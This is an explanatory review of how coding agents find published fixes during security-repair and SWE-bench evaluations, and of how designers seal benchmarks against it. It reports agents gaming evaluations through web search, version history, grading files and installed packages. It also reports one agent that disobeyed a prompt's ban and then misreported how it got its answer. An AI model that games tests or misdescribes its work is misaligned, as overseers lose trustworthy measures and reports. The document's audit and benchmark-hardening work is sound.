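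A test of whether the disguise itself made tasks harder used 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had cut its score by about a quarter, which here would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks. This suggests that the disguise lowers scores mostly by removing the model's familiarity with the tasks, although 19 solved tasks from one model are thin evidence.

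However, an agent can be familiar with a project without remembering a particular fix. Renaming hurt performance most, and over 80% of the agents' extra steps went into exploring the code. On one bug in the web framework Django, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but produced the same patch. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it.

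### OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and leakage as the two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

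To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much the three models revealed. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI also checked whether its questions had revealed too much of them. All three models could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

Some of these examples are much stronger evidence that a fix was in the training data than a similar patch would be. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix and the line numbers of the change, which it could not have worked out by reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from code that a fix had deleted, but this is less conclusive because the model could have learned the comment from the older code.

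The faulty tests can also favor models for what they remember about a project. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could fix the problem as described and still fail the tests.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks the models remembered. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each task description piece by piece and check whether the models supplied details they had not been given. Each model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The 18% figure comes closer to measuring memorised fixes, because the 65% figure also counts names of files and functions, which a model familiar with the project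 might guess.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged ones out of Claude Opus 4.7's main scores. As with BenchChecker, the remaining tasks may differ in difficulty from those removed.

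## A study of 112 bugs in which agents found the fix during the run

Researchers usually have to infer whether a model remembers a published fix. There is better evidence when an agent finds the fix during the run, because its log records the pages it opened and the commands it ran. In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used such logs to show three ways an agent can come across the answer. Their 112 tasks are security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects, with 62 tasks in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. They built the collection to study how a benchmark's set-up changes its scores, not to rank models.

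Their standard set-up closes all three routes. For the cases below, they left one route open and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A web search for the xz fix

One task was the endless loop in xz. The researchers left Claude Code's web search and page-opening tools on, which is the default. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests about `ReadUvarint`, and the last one opened the fix commit. Eleven turns later it submitted a patch that passed both the PoC and the developer's test. In its closing message it wrote that the patch "follows the same approach used in the Go standard library fix" and gave the address of the page it had opened.

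Go's developers had already repaired the same fault in the standard library, so looking up their repair was a sensible way to start, and most programmers would have done the same. The agent didn't hide what it had done, but its patch got the same score as one written without help.

Turning off the two web tools is not enough, so Le and colleagues also cut off the network. The agent still has to reach the model that runs it, so they connect its container (the isolated environment it works in) to an internal network with a relay that passes requests to the model. The agent can't reach anything else on the internet, so the designers have to install the project's libraries beforehand.

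### An earlier fix in bluemonday's history

The Go package bluemonday removes dangerous code from HTML. It had a flaw in how it used a lower-casing function to compare tag names. The bug description called this a regression of issue 56, an old problem that had come back. For this run, the researchers kept the project's full version history.

The agent searched the history for issue 56, looking for the original repair, and found a commit containing the change that the new flaw needed. Its edits followed that commit almost line for line, and the patch passed the PoC and the developer's test. Le and colleagues call the search "a perfectly reasonable strategy for understanding a regression" and say that a developer would do exactly the same.

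This is the hardest of the three cases to call leakage. The commit repaired an earlier issue and was not the published fix for the flaw in the task, and any maintainer would have had access to it. It was also older than the vulnerable version, so a freeze that deletes only later commits would have left it in place.

The researchers' stricter safeguard is to delete the whole history and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. This prevents agents from finding the fix in the history, but it removes information that some repair systems are designed to use, including the four-agent system that Fu and colleagues tested on SEC-bench. A designer who wants to keep the older history could delete the later commits and check the remaining ones for the fix.

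### Readable grading files in a PHP task

The PHP task was to fix a crash in phpdbg, PHP's debugger. In an early version of their set-up, the researchers ran the agent as root, the account with full control of the system, to avoid permission errors when it built software or installed libraries. The folder with the build instructions also held the reference fix and the developer's test, and the agent could read all of it.

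When they recreated this set-up, the agent's first six actions all involved that folder. A settings file there contained the fix commit's identifier, the location of the reference fix and the address of the original bug report. The agent's edits were identical to the developers' fix.

The agent had good reason to open the folder, because the prompt told it to look there for information about the task. Copying the answer is harder to defend, although Le and colleagues mention no rule against it.

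To prevent leaks, the researchers keep the agent's files and the grading files apart. A script copies only what the agent may see into a separate folder, leaving out any reference to the fix. The agent runs under an ordinary account, and the scoring program gets access to the full folder after the agent has stopped. The researchers stress that permission to read the wrong folder is enough to cause the leak, even without root access.

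All three cases are single runs, so they show that each route works but not how much it raises a score. The agent might have repaired these flaws anyway. In the sealed set-up, the same model with different agent software stopped the PoC in 84.8% of the 112 tasks.

### How often such faults arise

Le and colleagues describe five faults, including the three leaks, that they call incidental because each affects only some of the tasks. In one complete run, a single fault could affect between about 5% of the 112 tasks (roughly 6), for readable grading files, and about 32% (roughly 36), for a clash between tests. They give no separate figures for web searches or version history.

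The clash between tests makes correct patches fail. In one task from the web framework Fiber, the agent repaired the flaw correctly, then added its own tests, as instructed. The developer's test changed the same file, and the scoring program recorded a failure because it could not combine the two sets of changes. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developer's test.

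The remaining fault was a delay. Claude Code sent each shell command to a smaller model for a safety check, but the researchers' relay had no connection to that model, so each check took about two minutes to time out. With the study's usual limit of 30 minutes per task, 15 commands would use up all the time. The relay was part of the system that kept the agent off the internet, so that system had caused the delay. Changing a setting fixed it.

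Leaks raise scores and these other faults lower them, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. An agent that often searches the web gains more from an open network, and one that writes many tests loses more to clashes. The researchers point out that a fault affecting 5% of tasks can change the order of a leaderboard.

### What 13 benchmarks and datasets ship

The researchers also examined 13 benchmarks and datasets used to evaluate repair. Six come with the project's full version history, including the fix commit.

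| Version history | Benchmarks and datasets |
|---|---|
| Full, not cleaned | SEC-bench, ARVO, ExtractFix and Vul4C (C and C++ flaws); VJBench (Java flaws); Multi-SWE-bench (ordinary bugs in several languages) |
| Partly cleaned | SWE-bench and Agentless (ordinary bugs); PatchAgent (C and C++ flaws) |
| Cleaned | Vul4J (Java flaws) |
| None supplied | Big-Vul, CVEfixes and VADER (collections of vulnerability data) |

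Partial cleaning can leave much of a project's history in place. PatchAgent, a repair system that the survey counts as a benchmark, removes the history from the copy of the project where it applies patches, but not from the copy its agent reads. SWE-bench cleans its Python tasks thoroughly, deleting the link to the online project, the release tags and any leftover commits. In its other tasks, it deletes only the link.

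None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level. PatchAgent and Agentless give the agent no web tools, which has much the same effect if the agent can't run its own commands. SEC-bench's containers allow outgoing connections.

The survey shows what an agent could find, but not whether any agent found it. Five of the 13 benchmarks were also designed for older repair tools, so their history probably did little harm until researchers began using them with agents.

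The finding on SEC-bench affects how to read the *PatchBench* results. If the Maryland researchers used SEC-bench as supplied, their agents had the fix commits in the project's history and possibly a network connection, so some of the close matches may be fixes the agents copied during the run. These could be identified from the agents' logs.

### A fixed copy among the installed packages

An agent can still find the fix after designers have deleted the history and cut off the network. Endor Labs, a security vendor, publishes a leaderboard of coding agents. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes what the company's staff found when they read the logs behind some unusually high scores.

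The leaderboard uses SusVibes, a benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that tests whether agents write secure code. Agents write features rather than repair existing code. The researchers delete a feature that developers once wrote insecurely and later fixed, and ask the agent to write it again. Tests check whether the new version works and whether it is secure. The developers' fixed version is still a correct answer, so it can leak just as it does in a repair benchmark.

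One task came from Mako, a Python library for making web pages and other text from templates. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked in the `.tox` folder, where a testing tool keeps installed packages. It found a working copy of Mako with the fixed function and copied that function character for character, including a comment with an issue number. The agent wrote that this copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". But Compagna found no earlier draft or reasoning in the log, so the agent's explanation is poor evidence of how it got the answer.

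Programmers often read the source code of an installed library to see how it behaves, but Endor Labs' prompt ruled that out in this case. It banned searching the version history, searching the web, downloading the project and "any other method of recovering an existing fix". Such a ban works only if the agent obeys it, so removing the files that contain the fix is more reliable.

To keep the fix out of the SusVibes task descriptions, Zhao and colleagues had a model write each one from the vulnerable version of the code. But they built the software environment from the fix commit, using an agent that installed the project and ran its tests. This may be how the fixed copy got into `.tox`, since returning the source code to an earlier version does not change an installed copy. This explanation is an inference from the two accounts, but it fits the instructions on the project page, LeiLiLab's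 *SusVibes*, which give agents a ready-made environment with the code in `/project`, the same folder that contained `.tox`.

Compagna reports that the SusVibes team has since released a stronger dataset, but he mentions it as a remedy for unreliable tests, not for installed copies.

A freeze therefore has to cover installed packages as well as the repository. Suppose designers set a freeze at 9 March but build the environment in November. If another program in the environment depends on the vulnerable project, the installer may fetch that project's newest release, which includes the fix. Designers can avoid this by installing only package versions from before the freeze and searching the finished environment for other copies of the project. They also need to test the reference fix outside the agent's environment. Le and colleagues use a separate copy for this, and they recommend clearing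 files left over from earlier builds.

Installed copies were the source of the leak in only 6 of the 182 cases that Compagna counts as confirmed cheating, while 137 involved recall from training data. In many of the recall cases, the agent reproduced long comments from the published fix word for word or wrote a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the task, which is much better evidence of memory than similar code.

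Removing these cases and correcting the scoring changed some results a lot. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working and secure code in 14.5% of tasks, down from 23.5%. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, and its staff decided which cases counted as cheating. Classifying the Mako case required less judgement, because the log shows the agent opening the file.

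### P2Patch holds back the exploits used for scoring

P2Patch, a repair system from Simon Fraser University and other institutions, uses one agent to patch a flaw and another to attack the patch. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested it on 101 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects. They gave the agents the source code, the type of weakness, the suspected lines and the build instructions. They withheld the CVE number, the published fix, the advisory's description of how to exploit the flaw, and the exploits used to score the patches. They also turned off web access.

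Withholding the CVE number removes an obvious search term. It may also make a model less likely to recall a memorised fix, since OpenAI found with Gemini 3 Flash that an identifier alone can be enough to prompt one.

The attacking agent first writes a PoC, and the patching agent changes the code until the PoC no longer works. The attacker then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw. If it finds one, the patch must block that too, and this can repeat for up to four rounds. In 41% of runs, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original PoC.

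The researchers run their own exploits, which they wrote by hand, only after the repair is finished. Neither agent has seen these exploits, so the patching agent cannot tailor its work to them. An exploit that fails to run properly, for example because the software doesn't build, doesn't count as blocked.

The published fix blocks 324 of these exploits but not the other 66. A flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives, shows why the researchers wanted both kinds. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path begins with the path of that folder. But if the chosen folder was called `target`, files written to a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL` also passed the check. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

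Copying the published fix would block all 324 exploits in the larger group and none of the 66 in the smaller one, so it cannot raise a system's score on the smaller group. Memorization could still raise that score, because developers later closed at least 14 of the gaps and a model may have memorized those repairs.

P2Patch, using Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked an average of 84.7% of the exploits in the larger group and 62.5% in the smaller one. A single attempt by the same model without the attacking agent blocked 78.1% and 42.1%.

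Iranmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model was trained on the advisories, fixes or exploits, which may have inflated all the scores. Some of the flaws date from 2012, so this material had plenty of time to enter the training data. They argue that memorization is less likely to explain the difference between P2Patch and the single attempt, because both use the same model. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since extra rounds also give a model more chances to reproduce a memorized fix. Le and colleagues make a similar argument about their own experiments, and add that a model reproducing published fixes should have passed the developer's tests more often.

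As another safeguard, P2Patch gives each run its own Git worktree, a working copy that normally shares the repository's version history. This separates the runs, but it hides the fix from the agent only if that history contains no later commits.

### Bulkhead sets the acceptance rules first

*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits what the model can see much more tightly. It is designed for one type of flaw, in which a program inside a container gets a more privileged program outside it to open a file beyond the container's boundary.

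Before the model writes anything, Bulkhead records the rules for accepting a patch in a file called a Patch Manifest. The file specifies the exact version of the code, what an attacker can do, the security property the patch must restore, the PoC, and the normal behaviour the patch must preserve. Fixing the rules in advance stops the system from redefining the flaw or lowering the standard once it has a patch to judge.

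The rule about normal behaviour matters because some published fixes break it. Three past fixes for such flaws blocked all symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. This stopped the attack but also disabled safe links. A patch that copies one of those fixes will fail if the manifest requires safe links to keep working.

The model receives a summary of the attack, excerpts from the relevant code and the security rule. It has no tools and no access to the project's files, so it cannot search the web, read the version history or open an installed copy. A separate program applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and builds it. A model checker then checks every possible state of a simplified version of the code for breaches of the rules. If the patch fails at one of these steps, the model receives an error message or an example of the breach and can try twice more. It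 does not receive the results of the PoC or the tests of normal behaviour.

These limits stop the model from looking up the fix or reading it in an answer file, but they also make the task narrower. The model repairs code that Bulkhead has already selected, whereas an agent normally has to find that code itself. In the main repair test, the researchers also supplied vulnerability reports that people had checked.

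To reduce the risk of memorised fixes, they chose 25 flaws disclosed after 30 September 2024, the stated training cutoff of GPT-5.1. Bulkhead with GPT-5.1 produced patches that passed every check for 24 of them. However, some fixes may have been public before the flaws were disclosed, as with xz, so checking the dates of the fix commits would give more protection.

Without feedback from the model checker, the number of successful Bulkhead patches fell from 24 to 17. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the feedback, because the same check guides the repair and helps decide whether it passes. P2Patch avoids this problem by scoring patches with exploits its agents have never seen. Bulkhead's PoC and tests of normal behaviour do give some independent evidence, and none of its 24 successful patches left the original exploit working.

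Fan and colleagues also used Bulkhead to find 20 previously unknown flaws and write patches for them. Because these flaws had no published fixes, the model had no fix to copy and the researchers had no reference to compare its patches with.

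## SWE-bench Pro and the repair of a leaking benchmark

Few benchmarks can rely on flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so most designers have to find and close the leaks in their tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, shows how hard this is. Its tasks are ordinary bugs and new features rather than security flaws, but many come from public projects with public fixes, as in a security repair benchmark, and agents found those fixes in the same ways.

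The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and made 731 of them public. According to Scale Labs, the company's research site, the public tasks come only from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected these licences to deter model developers from training on the code. But a licence doesn't stop an agent from reading the fix during a run. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

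### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

The AI company Poolside became suspicious when a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to version history left in the task environments. They removed it, then found that agents had other ways to cheat. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks the company used leaked fixes to some degree, through version history or web search. Poolside patched its own copies and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

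Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured how often this happened. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. Cursor gave the auditing model each task and the agent's log, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from a later commit in the project's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

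Cursor then removed the version history before each run and blocked network access, except to the sites that installers download libraries from. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

For Opus 4.8, that is a loss of about 103 tasks, although it had retrieved the fix in about 400 of its successful runs. It could apparently have passed about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix, by working one out or remembering it. The share of runs that retrieve a fix therefore overstates how much a leak raises the score. The sealed score may still be a little too high. Jain calls the network filter a "best-effort control", and a site that supplies libraries may also offer a newer release of the project under repair, which could contain the fix.

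### How Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs

In September 2026, Scale AI published a broader audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 3,810 passing runs in 29 groups, each containing one model's runs on one benchmark. The five benchmarks, which include Scale's own SWE-bench Pro V1.0, test general software and computer work, not security repair.

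The researchers call a pass unearned if the run gets full marks without showing the ability the task is meant to test. They treat every pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it. An unearned pass becomes a confirmed violation only if the log shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its score or was meant to. In one test-writing task, for example, an agent put its tests in a new file although the scoring rules required an existing one. It passed anyway, and the researchers counted the pass as unearned but not a violation.

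The audit begins with a pre-scan, in which an ordinary program searches each log for signs that the agent read version history, contacted outside websites or touched the scoring files. If the agent read a commit, the program also compares that commit with the patch the agent submitted. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, GPT-5.6 opened the fix commit and submitted a nearly line-for-line copy. The two shared 78% of their identifiers, such as function names, but their text similarity was only 45%. The agent had reworded the documentation, changed the style of the quotation marks and made other small edits, so a comparison of the text alone could easily have missed the copying.

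A language model then judges every run, whether or not the pre-scan flagged it, and another model challenges the result. If the judge called the pass legitimate, the challenger looks for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the judge called it unearned, the challenger sees the verdict and its reasons, and checks whether the evidence supports the verdict. When the two disagree, a different model decides. This changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

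To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently read 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87%), but most of the runs fell into the same category, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance (κ = 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher was consistently harsher than the other. When they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automatic labels matched their judgment on all 31.

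This comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. The sample is also small, so a system that mislabelled 9% of clear cases would still get all 31 right about 5% of the time.

### Why the violation rates are only descriptive

The researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that the models had all passed, although the newest model in each family passed fewer of them. A task counts as a violation if any passing run on it contained a violation. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro V1.0.

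| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate was above 13%. The rise from 2% to 68% counts violations alone, and the rise in all unearned passes is much smaller, though still large. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations but another 29 unearned passes, so about 30% of its passes were already unearned. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 70%.

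Luo and colleagues call the rates descriptive because they took the runs from earlier evaluations with different settings. Some agents may have had network access or a full version history that others lacked. If Fable 5.1 ran in an environment without the later commits, it would have had few violations regardless of its inclinations. They therefore do not attribute the fall in violations to better alignment.

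The set of passed tasks also differs between models. A model that doesn't copy a fix may fail the task, and that task is then excluded from the rate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so the difference in tasks explains only about 7 percentage points of the fall.

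Opus 4.7 also had more chances to commit a violation, because it had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. With equal attempts, the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 might have been larger.

GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't rule out leakage from training data. The model passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol committed a violation. It may have worked out those fixes or remembered them from training. Remembering a fix requires no search or command, so it often leaves little trace in a log.

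### Repairing the ansible task

The researchers repaired three tasks as case studies, two from SWE-bench Pro and one from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. One of the SWE-bench Pro tasks was to write code to help Ansible choose a usable locale, the setting that controls a computer's language and text format. The environment contained Ansible's version history, including commits made after the version the agent was supposed to change. The agent searched the history of the relevant file, found the published fix, copied it and received full marks.

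The repair had to change the environment that the agent worked in, because changing the prompt or the scoring program would have left the fix there. The task's settings also contained the fix commit's identifier, but editing that field would not have helped because the benchmark software never executed it. The researchers tried one repair written by a person and one generated automatically. Both supplied a version history without the fix commit. For another Ansible task, they also cut off the network and added a check that rejected the environment if the fix commit was still present.

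They test each repair in three ways. First, they replay the agent's recorded actions in the rebuilt environment. In the locale task, the command that had displayed the fix now failed. Second, they submit the reference solution, which must still receive full marks, to check that the repair has not damaged the files or tests that a correct answer depends on. Third, agents attempt the task again from the beginning, and the same judges audit any new passes. In the locale task, fresh runs passed legitimately after either repair.

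The fresh runs are necessary because a task can accept the reference solution and still be too hard for any agent to solve without the leak. If no fresh run passes legitimately, the researchers call the task sealed but not yet ready for reuse.

### Blocking a route and closing the channel

Replay shows only that one recorded route to the protected information, such as opening a certain commit, no longer works. The channel, meaning the access that makes the information available, may offer many routes. Luo and colleagues consider a channel closed only if no fresh run reaches the information by any route. Even then, the result holds only for the agents, software and number of attempts they tested.

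In the other SWE-bench Pro task, an early repair blocked the commit that an agent had opened, and the replay failed as intended. But a copy of the withheld test was still readable elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh runs read it. The researchers removed the copy and ran the task again with two models. No run reached the protected information, and one passed legitimately.

A few clean runs alone are weak evidence that a benchmark no longer leaks. If an agent would find a remaining leak in one run out of seven, there is about a 29% chance that it would miss the leak in eight runs in a row. Designers can be more confident if they also search the finished environment for copies of the fix and the withheld tests.

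The task from Agents' Last Exam asked for a machine-readable description of an industrial robot. Three models had found an existing description online, each in a different repository. Blocking those three addresses would have stopped the models from reusing those descriptions but left the rest of the web open, so the researchers cut off outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed, by Fable 5. The task was still solvable, but the original passes had made it look much easier than it was.

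The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made an earlier repair to SWE-bench Pro, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The team gave the agent a new version history with a single commit and blocked five GitHub addresses. This stops the obvious lookups, but the same code may be available on other sites. The team warns that its repairs may not be comprehensive and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

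### Checking a freeze again as models change

A leak's effect on scores can vary widely from one model to the next. When Cursor sealed SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1. Testing only Opus 4.6 would have suggested that the open history and network hardly mattered. Scale's audit similarly found that Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 committed none, while the reverse was true of only one task.

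New models won't necessarily exploit leaks more often. Jain found smaller gaps for GPT models, and the newest models in Scale's audit had far fewer violations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several other studies and finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more.

Whether an agent looks for the published fix depends on the set-up as well as the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly all the models tested still looked for the fix in a sealed environment. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, but it had looked up the fix in more than half of Cursor's runs. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A freeze that seems safe with one prompt and one agent may therefore fail with others.

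Designers also need to check which copy of the benchmark they are using. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed later commits from its environments, but Cursor's copies were older than that repair. Programs installed in the environment can also be newer than the freeze. In one task about a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq. That copy already contained the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

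A freeze is easier to check if it is tied to a date. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes an environment with no network access and no version history from after the original bug report. Anyone can check that history by looking at the date of its newest commit. But a date rule would not have removed the older commit that the agent found in the bluemonday case.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how much leakage remains after such a seal in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They deleted later commits, turned off the network, and ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of ordinary software tasks in nine programming languages. The agents still tried to obtain the fix in 59% to 91% of runs. None succeeded through the version history or the project's website, but according to a panel of three language models, the agents successfully used remembered code in 23% to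 34% of runs. These last figures are uncertain, because human reviewers agreed with the panel about success in only 70% of the sealed runs they checked.

Telling the agents to write their own solution, and not to look up or recall an existing one, cut the attempts to between 9% and 14%. The panel still found that agents had successfully used remembered code in 4% to 9% of the sealed runs.

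## Flaws disclosed after training, in the 1Password study and CVE-Bench

Sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from recalling fixes it memorised in training, so some researchers also use a freeze by date. They choose only flaws whose fixes became public after the model's training cutoff, and they give the agent the software as it was before the fix. If the stated cutoff is accurate, the model can't have seen the fix in training, so researchers don't need to search the training data or estimate its contents with a tool like BenchChecker.

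### Rules for sorting flaws by date

Few researchers write down exactly how they apply a cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) gives the most precise rules, though it tests whether agents can exploit flaws in operating system kernels, not repair them. Its designers sort CVEs into an older and a newer group by comparing each publication date with the model's stated cutoff. If the cutoff is a specific day, CVEs published that day go in the older group. If the developer gives only a month, CVEs from that month go in neither group. With a cutoff of "December 2025", a CVE from 30 November would go in the older group, one from 12 December in neither, and one from 2 January in the newer group. The designers do not sort tasks for Kimi K2.5 because they found no cutoff from its developer.

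A CVE can appear long after the fix, as it did for the xz flaw. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a study of 312 flaws in Java software, in which the fix came before the CVE in about 86% of cases. It also describes a flaw in gVisor, a program that isolates containers. The fixed version came out on 12 November 2023, 445 days before the CVE.

*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) applies a stricter rule to the different task of finding the commit that fixed a known flaw. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had a cutoff of October 2023. The researchers chose 25 flaws disclosed after 1 January 2024 and confirmed that the fix commits also came after the cutoff.

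These rules determine which flaws to use, not which software releases the agent may see. No published repair benchmark seems to give the agent every vendor release up to a stated date and none after it.

### 1Password's six flaws

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a study of repairs to six newly disclosed flaws. It covers one flaw each in Linux, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The researchers chose recent flaws because the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes. They also chose flaws that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths.

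The models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in Android apps, lists their stated cutoffs as December 2025 and January 2026. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for each combination of three environments and nine prompts. Some prompts gave correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and others gave wrong information.

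| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fully fixed, with no other change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of patches to fall in the top row. According to SecurityBrief UK, their reason was that the models probably knew the projects' code, even if they did not know the flaws. A freeze by date does not remove that familiarity. Wrong information in some prompts explains only part of the shortfall, since only 31% of patches fell in the top row when the models received carefully checked, correct information, compared with 15% when they received wrong information.

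The study doesn't show how much memorised fixes raise scores on older flaws, because it has no older flaws for comparison. The tasks were also unusually complex and the grading was strict. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows tried to block the path to the dangerous code without removing the code. In Spring AI, for example, the models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input before it reached an unsafe function that evaluates expressions. A proper repair would replace that function with a restricted one. Many benchmarks that run only a PoC would accept the filter as a fix, so the 26.0% is not comparable with Codex's 97.3% on SEC-bench.

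Choosing new flaws also did not stop models from looking up published fixes. 1Password excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to seek out the published fix. If all 400 had counted as complete fixes, the figure in the top row would have risen from 26.0% to 30.6%. That is still far below 67%, but an extra four or five points could easily change the order of two systems on a leaderboard.

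1Password sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in results that draw attention to security risks. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) argues that the figures are unreliable because, by the paper's own account, its grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. If that is right, some patches in the top row are defective and the true rate is below 26.0%. But 1Password later acknowledged feedback that its limits on the agents may have held them back. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, so other researchers can regrade them.

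### CVE-Bench's 20 Python flaws

Gatti Pinheiro's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a smaller test called CVE-Bench, which he built himself for about $100. At least two separate benchmarks from 2025 have the same name. One tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications, and the other tests repair.

Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark has 20 flaws from 18 Python projects, all from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent receives one of three descriptions: the full advisory, a report of what an attacker can do that doesn't give the flaw's location in the code, or the exact location with only a hint about the flaw. The agent has 20 turns to repair the code, and the repair is then checked with a hidden security test and the project's existing tests.

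To make it harder for agents to look up the fix, Gatti Pinheiro gave them no command line. They could read, search and edit files and run the test program pytest. This removes the easiest ways to search the version history or download the fix. It is weaker than cutting off the network, because agents can still run their own Python code by putting it in tests.

GPT-5.5 did best, repairing the flaw in 30 of 60 runs. The much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano succeeded in 29, and Poolside's two models in 19 and 20. With the full advisory, GPT-5.5 repaired 12 of the 20 flaws, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78%, so the benchmark only roughly measures how well the model repairs new flaws.

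The turn limit also lowered the scores. GPT-5.5 often used up its turns reading and searching without making an edit. In one run on python-multipart, a library for reading uploaded forms, it found that the code needed limits on the number and size of headers. On its last turn it added settings for the limits, but not the code to enforce them. A failure like this is weak evidence of whether the model depends on memorised fixes.

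Gatti Pinheiro writes that all 20 flaws came after the training cutoffs of all five models. That may not be true for GPT-5.5, whose cutoff was December 2025. Sixteen of the flaws became public after March 2026, but the other four are older, and the set includes flaws from late 2025. He also says that a fix may predate its CVE, but considers it less likely that the training data contains the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix together. Without all three, the fix would be harder to connect with the task, but a model could still learn it from the commit alone.

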